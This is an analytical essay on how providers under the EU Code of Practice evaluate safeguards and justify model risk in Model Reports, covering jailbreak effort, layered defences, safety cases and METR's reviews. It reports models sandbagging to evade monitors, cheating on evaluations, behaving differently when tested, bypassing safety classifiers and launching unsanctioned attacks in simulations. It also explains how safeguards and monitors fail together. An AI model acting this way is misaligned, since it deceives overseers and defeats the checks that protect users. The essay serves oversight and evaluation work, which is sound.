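Every signatory of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must write a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.3, the report must compare the systemic risk when safety and security mitigations are in place with the risk when the model is "fully elicited". Full elicitation means bringing out everything the model can do, for instance with further training, better prompts, suitable tools and more computing power for each answer. The Code calls for testers who are at least as good at this as the attackers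 in the provider's own scenarios. Testers should normally get access to a version of the model without safety training, if the provider has one.

Anthropic's June 2026 models illustrate the comparison. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, so the classifiers remove the extra danger for most users. An attacker who gets past them has something close to Mythos 5, so the comparison also needs an estimate of how hard the classifiers are to bypass.

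Testers can easily underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scores 48% on a test of correcting errors in laboratory procedures, but 63% after adjusting for refusals. Suppose attackers would succeed 60% of the time with an unprotected model, and the safeguards stop 95% of attackers. The remaining risk is 3%. If weak testing had put the success rate at 20%, the provider would report a remaining risk of 1%, understating it by two thirds even though its figure for the safeguards was right.

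A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Researchers have less evidence that models sandbag unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an automated search of over 2,700 records of past tests, which found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

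Evaluations can also overstate a model's skill if the model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

Evaluators therefore need to look at what the model did as well as its score. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model behaved oddly in 5% of its runs, five random samples would include none of those runs 77% of the time, so the AI Office should use its right to ask for more.

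### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a process for testing safeguards against misuse. A provider might follow it, for example, because its hosted model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

The provider starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. For example, a person with a biology degree, €10,000 and three months must not get reliable help with most of the work, assuming they don't have an approved researcher's account. A requirement like "the model must be safe" is useless because no test result could clearly contradict it.

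Next, the provider lists its safeguards. The institute divides them into system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep attackers out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. Our provider might have refusals and classifiers as system safeguards and identity checks as access safeguards, but no maintenance safeguards. It would then learn about new jailbreaks only by accident. This process doesn't cover protection against theft of the model.

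The third step is to gather evidence. A fixed set of harmful requests is easy to rerun and allows comparisons between versions, but a company may have trained its model on similar requests. Human red-teamers, who act as attackers, can change their approach when something fails. Automated attackers can make far more attempts. The institute also wants third parties to collect some of the evidence or check the company's own.

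Under the Code, the more the decision to proceed relies on a safeguard, the more thorough the evidence for it must be. A light test of the classifier is enough if the provider would release its virus model without it, but the test should be severe if the classifier is the only reason the risk is acceptable. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the provider has searched for evaluators and found none. A provider that finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty.

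The provider then plans when to test again. It might rerun the evaluation every three months, after any change to the classifier, and whenever a new jailbreak becomes public. It should decide in advance what result would make it restrict the model. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks on Astra before its release and found no material loss of protection. Such a test is useful for checking whether old weaknesses have returned, but it would not reveal new jailbreaks.

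Finally, the provider decides whether the evidence and the plan together satisfy the original requirement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that draws on such tests.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The institute often measures a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one for every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The figures from its report and from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by team member Davies (2025), show that the times vary enormously.

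| What the institute compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Different kinds of request to the same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The change between the two systems in the first row is about 40-fold. Experts broke the earlier system using a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new attack for the later one. Companies made the later system harder to attack by adding safeguards and testing them. Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

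If an expert charged €150 an hour, seven hours of work would raise the cost of a jailbreak from €25 to about €1,050, which a criminal group could easily pay. The benefit is larger against novices, who the UK AI Security Institute expects would need far longer. But a novice can also copy a jailbreak that an expert has published.

So the speed of repair matters as well. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find a new jailbreak, the provider needs three days to notice and fix it, and the attacker then starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak three days out of four, or 75% of the time. If the provider fixed each jailbreak in one day, that would fall to 50%. If repairs still took three days but the provider made the search take ten, it would be 3 days out of 13, or 23%.

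Human hours have also become a less complete measure of the effort an attack takes. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers can now replace some expert time with computing power, so evaluators should report both. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated testing of Astra took about 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent processors, counting only the model under attack. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $300,000. An attacker could spend less, because the testing was a broad search and an attacker needs only one success.

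The comparison between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, uses refusal rates rather than effort. The cybersecurity figures come from OpenAI, and the biology figures come from SecureBio, which tested a version with safeguards.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreak requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Biology requests refused that should be | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests answered | 99% | 95.3% |

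In biology, the share of harmful requests that got through fell by half, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more readily rather than from better judgement. The cybersecurity comparison probably makes Astra look better than it is, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests consist of prompts that other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models.

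OpenAI also hired four outside firms to attack Astra. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it get around the company's policies without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added mitigations. These testers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't. A provider that relied only on the outside result would have overestimated how well its safeguards worked.

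A similar caution applies to Fable 5. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, a news digest, reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing and bug bounties had found no universal jailbreak. Assuming a steady rate of discovery, 1,000 hours could pass without one even if testers found one about every 330 hours on average, which is about two months' full-time work for one person.

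Jailbreak tests reveal little about a model that misbehaves without being asked. To test for this, OpenAI simulated over 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But in September, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better on ordinary work and worse in unusual situations, which matter most for loss of control.

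Testers also have to check whether the model works around its own safeguards. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 bypassing safety classifiers during internal use. These and similar behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate just below that, 10 million completions could still include hundreds of cases. The figure also excludes any cases the monitors missed.

### What several layers achieve together

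Most providers rely on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts against a model with three layers. In separate tests, refusals stop 90% of attempts, a classifier stops 95% and account monitoring stops 80%. If the layers fail independently, the number of attempts that succeed is

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1.

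Now suppose that half of the attempts that pass the refusals also pass the classifier. The number becomes

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 10.

| Attempts remaining after | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier | 5 | 50 |
| Account monitoring | 1 | 10 |

In the second case, the classifier still misses 50 of the 1,000 attempts, but the refusals miss all 50 too. A provider that tested each layer separately would get the same three percentages in both cases and could misjudge the remaining risk by a factor of ten.

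The true figure could be worse still. If account monitoring also missed those 50 attempts, all 50 would succeed. The separate results are compatible with any number of successful attempts from 0 to 50. Without a joint test, the provider can therefore safely claim only the 95% that its strongest layer achieves, not the 99.9% calculated by assuming that the layers fail independently.

Some safeguards that look like two layers work as one. In OpenAI's two-stage misuse monitor for Astra, for example, the second stage judges only the conversations that the first picks out. If each stage catches 90% of harmful conversations, the pair catches

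0.90 × 0.90 = 81%,

which is less than either would catch alone. Two independent layers that both checked every conversation would catch 99%. OpenAI reduces the danger by running more than one classifier in the first stage and passing on whatever any of them flags. Still, a provider should count such a pair as a single layer.

### When one weakness defeats several layers

Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when one weakness or event defeats several layers at once. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators. More generators in the same place would not have helped much.

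Layers built on similar models tend to share weaknesses because they learn from similar material. A company might make its classifier from a smaller version of the model it protects, train both on examples generated by the same model, and label those examples under the same policy. If the main model then fails to detect that a disguised request is harmful, the classifier will often fail too. A mistake in the policy is even harder to catch, because if the policy leaves out a dangerous technique, the model learns to answer questions about it and the classifier learns to let the answers through.

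Measures can also fail together for reasons outside the models. A faulty software update can switch off several filters, and someone who steals a vetted researcher's account may face looser classifiers and less suspicious reviewers at once.

OpenAI trains Astra to handle biology requests separately from its classifiers and offline mitigations "to decorrelate our safeguards". This removes one source of shared mistakes, but the safeguards could still share an error in the company's view of which biology is dangerous. Safeguards that use different information may help more, like the internal monitor and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined.

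However, a monitoring model can differ too much from the model it guards. The UK institute warns that a weak monitor may fail to interpret an exchange that the stronger model interprets correctly.

To look for shared weaknesses, a provider can run the same attempts against each layer with the others switched off and record which attempts get through. In the example, if the refusals and the classifier failed independently, about 5 of 1,000 attempts would get past both. If 50 did, the provider would know that the two layers share weaknesses.

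This test uses a fixed list of attempts, whereas a real attacker looks for one that passes every layer, so testers also need to attack the complete system and adapt as they go. OpenAI told its outside testers which stage had blocked an attempt, which makes it easier to search for weaknesses that several stages share. The Frontier Model Forum sees value in both kinds of test, because separate tests locate a fault more precisely and combined tests can expose failures among parts that each work properly alone.

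A provider should also make some safeguards fail on purpose. It can disable the classifier in a test environment, or give testers an approved account to simulate a stolen one, and count how many more attempts succeed. If successes rise from 1 to 200 per 1,000 attempts, the other layers were contributing much less than the provider thought.

Joint tests have to be large. If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with 1,000 independent attempts has a 37% chance of finding no successes. The provider needs about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and many more to estimate the rate well. Rewordings of one idea would not each count as an independent attempt.

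### Measures that red-teamers cannot attack

An audit or an incident-reporting scheme can't be tested by trying to get past it, as a filter can, so much of the evidence about such measures is expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 technical and organisational measures. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN threats, and bias and discrimination.

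The survey found broad support for the measures, and at least 91% of the experts considered each one technically feasible. The table lists the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues identified as priorities and, for each, the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
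| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Risk committees, risk officers, internal audit and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

These figures are weak evidence of how much the measures reduce risk. An expert who thinks audits would prevent 2% of the harm can agree just as firmly as one who thinks they would prevent half. With 76 respondents, an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if the experts had been a random sample, which they weren't. The order of the measures near the top could easily be due to chance.

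The survey also assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. This excludes the main doubt about a governance measure, which is whether it will be done well. Someone can reasonably believe both that a good audit reduces risk and that most audits will be bad. Only 7.9% of the experts, about six people, came from industry, where they might have seen how such measures work in practice.

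The way Uuk and colleagues chose the measures also made agreement more likely. They selected measures from the literature partly because those measures plausibly reduced risk or experts had already recommended them, then refined the list after 15 workshop participants rated an earlier version. The survey is therefore more useful for deciding what to study next than for concluding that a provider has reduced its risk. Uuk and colleagues also call for empirical evidence of effectiveness.

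Later research has not fully filled this gap. For example, the framework scores from Stelling and colleagues measure commitments, not their effects. Outside testing has a better record because people can trace its results. Davies describes how the UK institute found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them and worked with the companies on repairs. Each test led to a change in a safeguard. It is less clear how much risk these changes removed, because the institute kept finding other attacks.

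### What drills, audits and records can show

Older industries have measured the effects of organisational measures directly, and some of their methods would work at AI companies.

A drill measures how quickly people act. A provider could invent a credible warning that its model is helping a criminal group, send it to the staff who normally receive such reports, and measure how long it takes to restrict the account. If a real attacker obtained 20 harmful answers an hour, cutting the response time from nine hours to two would reduce the total from 180 answers to 40. The provider should run the drill without notice, since staff who know the date will be waiting for the warning.

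Audits are harder to evaluate because a clean report may mean that the company is safe or that the auditor deferred to it. Esther Duflo and three other economists distinguished between these explanations in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a random group of plants, the auditors were instead assigned and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

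This is much stronger evidence than a survey, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. It suggests that an AI company's audit will reduce risk more if the company doesn't choose and pay the auditor. The result may not transfer completely, because auditors can measure a chimney's pollution with an instrument but have no equally reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

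Records from before and after a change can also mislead. When eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When hospitals across the Canadian province of Ontario adopted such checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. One possible reason is that staff can tick the boxes without having the conversations the checklist is meant to prompt. A company could complete a release review just as superficially.

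AI companies cannot compare death rates from catastrophes that have not happened, but they can count the kinds of failures that could lead to one. To test an incident-sharing scheme, for instance, its members could record how often a jailbreak reported by one company still worked at another a month later. A fall from 12 in 20 to 5 in 20 after the scheme began would be encouraging, but safeguards might have improved anyway, so the members should make the same count at developers outside the scheme. If those developers improved just as much, the scheme probably contributed little.

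## Writing the justification and having it reviewed

After testing its safeguards, a provider has refusal rates, the number of hours testers spent on attacks, and some expert opinions. It still has to explain why these results justify accepting the risk, and someone who did not write the explanation has to check it for flaws. Signatories of the Code put their explanation in the Model Report.

### What a Model Report contains

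Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. The provider must name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced the decision.

A reviewer can judge from the failure conditions how seriously the provider has thought about being wrong. "Someone finds a universal jailbreak and we have not fixed it within 72 hours" describes an event that either happens or doesn't, and the provider has to revise the report if it does. A condition like "Our safeguards may weaken over time" commits the provider to nothing, because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure.

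Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the provider to report its risk estimates, every relevant evaluation result, how testers ran and scored each evaluation, and what access and resources they had. The provider must also describe every safety mitigation, explain how it meets the Code's standard of robustness, and state its limitations. One limitation the Code mentions is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. Finally, the provider must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some advance warning.

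Under Measure 7.4, the provider attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and attaching a report does not mean the provider endorses it. The provider must explain why it chose these evaluators or, if it used none, why the Code allowed that.

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

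The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the full version can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The provider must still send an interim report without delay, which needs to contain only the justification and any news that materially changes the risk landscape. The AI Office may therefore have the provider's argument without most of the evidence for about three weeks. This delay is tolerable for a hosted model because the provider can still withdraw it, but it makes much less sense for an open-weight model.

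### The shortcut for similar models

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, so that a company releasing several related models doesn't have to assess each one from scratch. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, illustrates this with Anthropic's model family. If Anthropic has shown that Opus, its largest model, is safe, it can build on that result for the smaller Sonnet, provided it applies similar mitigations.

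The reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The provider must know it well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
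- it has no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker filter, that would materially raise the risk.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk and still need a full assessment for cyberattacks. If a model qualifies, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

The shortcut is sensible for a smaller version of a thoroughly examined model, but it has two weaknesses. A model launched before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment. The wording also allows small differences between models to add up. Suppose a provider fully assesses one model and then releases six more, each scoring one point higher on a virology test than the one before. If the provider compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, no single increase looks important, but the sixth model scores six points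 higher than the one that was fully assessed. Providers should therefore always compare new models with the fully assessed one.

If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. During that time, its customers can keep using a model whose justification depends on a comparison that is no longer valid.

### The safety case

The Code specifies what a Model Report must contain, but not how to organise the argument. Safety engineers use a format called a safety case for this. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment.

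The developer starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. A reviewer who disagrees can then point to the claim that fails.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) applies the format to a fictional developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of this harm above a set threshold. For this to be true, the risk must be below the threshold today, and the developer must be able to notice and reverse any increase before the risk crosses it. In the example, the developer has one month to do this, a figure that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. A real developer would use its own conservative estimate.

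To find today's risk, the developer has red-teamers attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It then uses an "uplift model" to calculate how far that effort would discourage attackers and how much harm the assistant would therefore add. The developer keeps testing after release and updates the estimate when attacks become easier.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how effort connects to harm. Let *N* be the number of people who attempt an attack each year, *d* the increase in each person's chance of success if the assistant helps fully, and *u* the share who get that help despite the safeguards. The assistant then adds

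*N* × *d* × *u* attacks a year.

With 100 attempts and an increase of 0.09 percentage points, an unprotected assistant (*u* = 1) adds 0.09 attacks a year. If each attack causes €10 billion of damage, the expected harm is €900 million a year. If the safeguards take so much effort to beat that nine in ten attackers give up on the assistant, *u* is 0.1 and the expected harm falls to €90 million a year.

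Suppose someone now publishes a jailbreak, and half of all attackers get help until the developer fixes it. The year's expected harm is €120 million if the fix comes within one month and €270 million if it comes after six. If the threshold were €150 million, the safety case would hold only because of the fast fix.

The weakness of this method is that it depends on how attackers respond to the effort that red-teaming measures, and nobody has good data on how many would-be terrorists give up after a week of failed prompts. The number of attempts is also a guess, and doubling it doubles the result. But a provider that uses only words such as "low" makes the same guesses without showing them, so a reviewer can't tell which one is wrong.

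### Three arguments that need different evidence

Developers justify a release in three main ways. Google DeepMind distinguishes an inability case, which relies on the model's limited capabilities, from a control case, which relies on mitigations. Some companies also argue from marginal risk.

| Argument | Evidence needed | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model could not give enough help even without safeguards | Tests of the fully elicited model, with refusals removed and good tools, that fall clearly short of what the harm requires | When the developer makes the model more capable, or someone finds better tools or prompts for it |
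| Safeguards: the model could help, but the measures prevent it | Attacks on the complete system by skilled testers, a measure of their effort, and proof that the company repairs weaknesses quickly | When a new jailbreak appears, the company changes a safeguard, or a thief gets the weights |
| Marginal risk: the model adds little to what people can already do | The same tests on the alternative, under the same conditions, and evidence that attackers can really get it | When the alternative disappears or gains better safeguards |

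The marginal argument can be more practical than estimating absolute risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data, but that a comparison can be meaningful even if the absolute probabilities are uncertain. The baseline might be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. A provider that uses this argument must still show that the total risk is acceptable.

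Companies can easily confuse these arguments. If a model scored 20% on a virology test and refused most of the questions, the refusals may explain the low score, so the two results may not be separate evidence of safety. A safeguard's good record can also mislead. If a filter has protected only weak models, attackers had little reason to work hard on breaking it, so two years without incident do not show that it can protect a strong one.

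For loss of control, developers can also argue that the model could cause the harm but would not try to. The evidence for this comes from alignment tests, and it is weaker if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

### A short justification and its weak points

Heron is a hypothetical hosted model with biological capabilities. Its developer is worried about a person with a biology degree who spends three months trying to make a known virus. The developer's acceptance criterion is that Heron may add no more than 0.002 such attacks a year, or one every 500 years. The developer's justification follows.

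1. Heron could help such a person. In a trial, 12 of 30 volunteers using Heron without safeguards wrote a workable plan, compared with 4 of 30 using only a search engine. *Tested.*
2. About 20 people a year would make a serious attempt, and Heron without safeguards would raise each person's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. It would therefore add 0.04 attacks a year. *Judgement.*
3. The company removed documents on altering pathogens from the training data, which cut the score on a specialist exam from 71% to 46%. The trial used this filtered model. *Tested.*
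4. Classifiers screen all biology questions, with looser settings for 300 vetted researchers. Outside experts attacked the public version for 400 hours and found no universal jailbreak. *Tested.*
5. No more than 5% of attackers would get past these controls, which leaves 0.002 attacks a year. *Judgement.*
6. The chief risk officer can switch off biology answers without anyone's approval. In a drill, this took five hours. *Tested.* The officer would use this power even if large customers objected. *Judgement.*
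7. The company warns DNA suppliers about new methods of attack, and their screening stops half of the remaining attempts. This leaves 0.001 attacks a year. *Judgement.*
8. The risk is half the permitted level, a safety margin of two. The justification fails if a universal jailbreak stays open for more than 72 hours, if Heron gains new laboratory tools, or if a major supplier stops screening. *Judgement.*

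The justification combines a design measure (the data filter), deployment measures (classifiers and vetting), a governance measure (the officer's power) and an ecosystem measure (the warnings to suppliers). Half of its claims rest at least partly on tests, but all the numbers used to turn the test results into a yearly risk are judgements.

A reviewer might start with the safety margin, because it comes entirely from screening by DNA suppliers, and the company has not shown that an attacker couldn't order from a supplier that doesn't screen. Without credit for screening, the estimate is 0.002, which is exactly the limit.

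The 5% figure has little support either. An attacker who works full-time for three months has about 500 hours, which is more than the testers spent. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but that result is still compatible with a rate of one about every 130 hours. A beginner would be slower than an expert, but the company hasn't measured by how much.

The trial is too small to support the conclusions that depend on it. Heron raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, but with 30 people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 48 points. If it were near the top of that range, Heron's help would be about 1.8 times as large as the company assumed, and the estimate without the suppliers would rise to roughly 0.0036 attacks a year. Writing a plan is also much easier than growing a virus, so the trial doesn't establish the 0.2 percentage points in the second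 claim.

The company tested only the public version, so its estimate leaves out the 300 researchers who have looser classifiers. If one of their accounts were stolen, that could matter more than all the jailbreak attempts. The reviewer should also ask how the model does on the exam when scientific papers are supplied in the prompt, since filtered models have done well under those conditions.

A company should be able to show that its classifier works in a test and, from its records, that every biology request went through it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

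These objections show that the company has not justified releasing Heron as planned, though they do not prove that Heron is dangerous. The company could send all biology questions to a weaker model at first, repeat the attack with more testers and hours, estimate the risk from vetted accounts separately, and treat the suppliers' screening as extra protection that the justification does not rely on.

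### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Reviewers of real companies' reports can also reject the argument for a conclusion without rejecting the conclusion itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's October review of the next report is a clearer example because it agreed with the conclusion.

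Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages. One section argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. The previous report had rated it "very low". The new argument has eight main claims:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed.
- Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
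- Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
- Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
- Mitigations are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
- They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could arise.
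- The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

The argument therefore combines what the models can do, what they tend to do and what the safeguards would stop. Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards in the worst case, where a model is misaligned everywhere and nobody knows. The section lists its limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. It also includes a review by Claude, which can help to find errors but cannot replace an independent reviewer, because the assessment is of Claude models.

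In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered for METR whether the risk was low as of July. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

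METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

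These findings explain why the conclusion that the risk was low depended so much on the models' limited capabilities. Tests that cannot rule out misalignment give only limited assurance that a model would not try to cause harm, and monitoring that is weaker than it looks gives only limited assurance that someone would stop it. The remaining argument is that the July models were not yet able to cause a catastrophe, and this argument weakens as models become more capable. METR's agreement that the risk was low could therefore go out of date quickly. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time METR's review appeared in October.

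In Anthropic's defence, a reviewer who sees only a report can judge only what the company wrote down, and Anthropic may have left out better evidence. It may equally have left out worse evidence, and reviewers would need more access to find out.

The review describes no response from Anthropic other than its comments before publication, but the company had just changed the terms for future reviews. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They also got company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. This arrangement is closer to the Code's idea of an independent evaluator, who must reach conclusions free from the provider's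 control.

Greater access did not make the evidence public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

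This is a reasonable compromise, because publishing secrets about how to speed up AI research could itself increase risk. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation. Giving a second organisation the same access would be more useful than publishing a longer summary of METR's findings.

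A review can be useful whatever it concludes. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorised access, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, and that staff found these, including a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR.

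### Providers choose their own tests and definitions

Under the Code, the provider decides what counts as acceptable risk, which tests to run and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that many of these decisions are value judgements that look like technical ones, and gives three examples:

- In some capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task.
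- OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released it anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. The company said it would accept no further loss.
- Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed itself to embedded outside evaluators a few days later.

How a company treats refusals can matter a great deal, as Astra's scores on laboratory procedures showed. OpenAI's choice was cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one, but the opposite choice could make a model look much safer.

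Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such choices are unavoidable. Providers would have to place each of their decisions in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind it. They could still decide as they liked, but the Office could compare decisions across providers and ask why one company's always differed from the rest.

The proposal would fill a gap, but a smaller one than it first appears, because signatories already have to explain in the Model Report how they scored their tests. They must also record key decisions and why they chose particular methods, and the AI Office can request that record. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and a common list would help. The line between values and technique is also less clear than the proposal implies. Testers can settle much of the dispute about refusals by running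 a copy of the model that does not refuse, but no experiment can determine how much loss of monitoring is too much.

A long taxonomy would probably fill up with stock phrases, so the AI Office could start with a few decisions that change results, such as how to count refusals, when to stop testing and which version of the model testers receive.

Providers should run their own tests, and an evaluator they did not choose should add some of its own. Having the regulator choose every test would be a mistake, because providers know their models best and developers can train for a fixed public test.

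Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic point that outsiders can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong, and companies do not generally make such safety claims in a structured, standardised form. For loss of control, there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on it. Companies cannot supply the missing measurements by disclosing their choices. The problem is less severe in biology, where a trial with volunteers gives a rough measure of something real.

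### Reports that outsiders cannot compare

OpenAI reports the share of jailbreak requests that Astra refuses, while Anthropic reports the number of serious vulnerabilities found per attempted attack on its classifiers. Nobody can tell from these figures which company's safeguards are stronger, because the attacks, the fields and the definitions of success all differ.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds the same problem in biology, where methods, baselines and reporting formats vary between providers. It adds that evaluations have mostly covered standard public products, with less attention to vetted access, and that the AI Office has little view of how companies respond to worrying findings. Of its nine recommendations, five have priority. Providers should

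- evaluate the biological risks of vetted access;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
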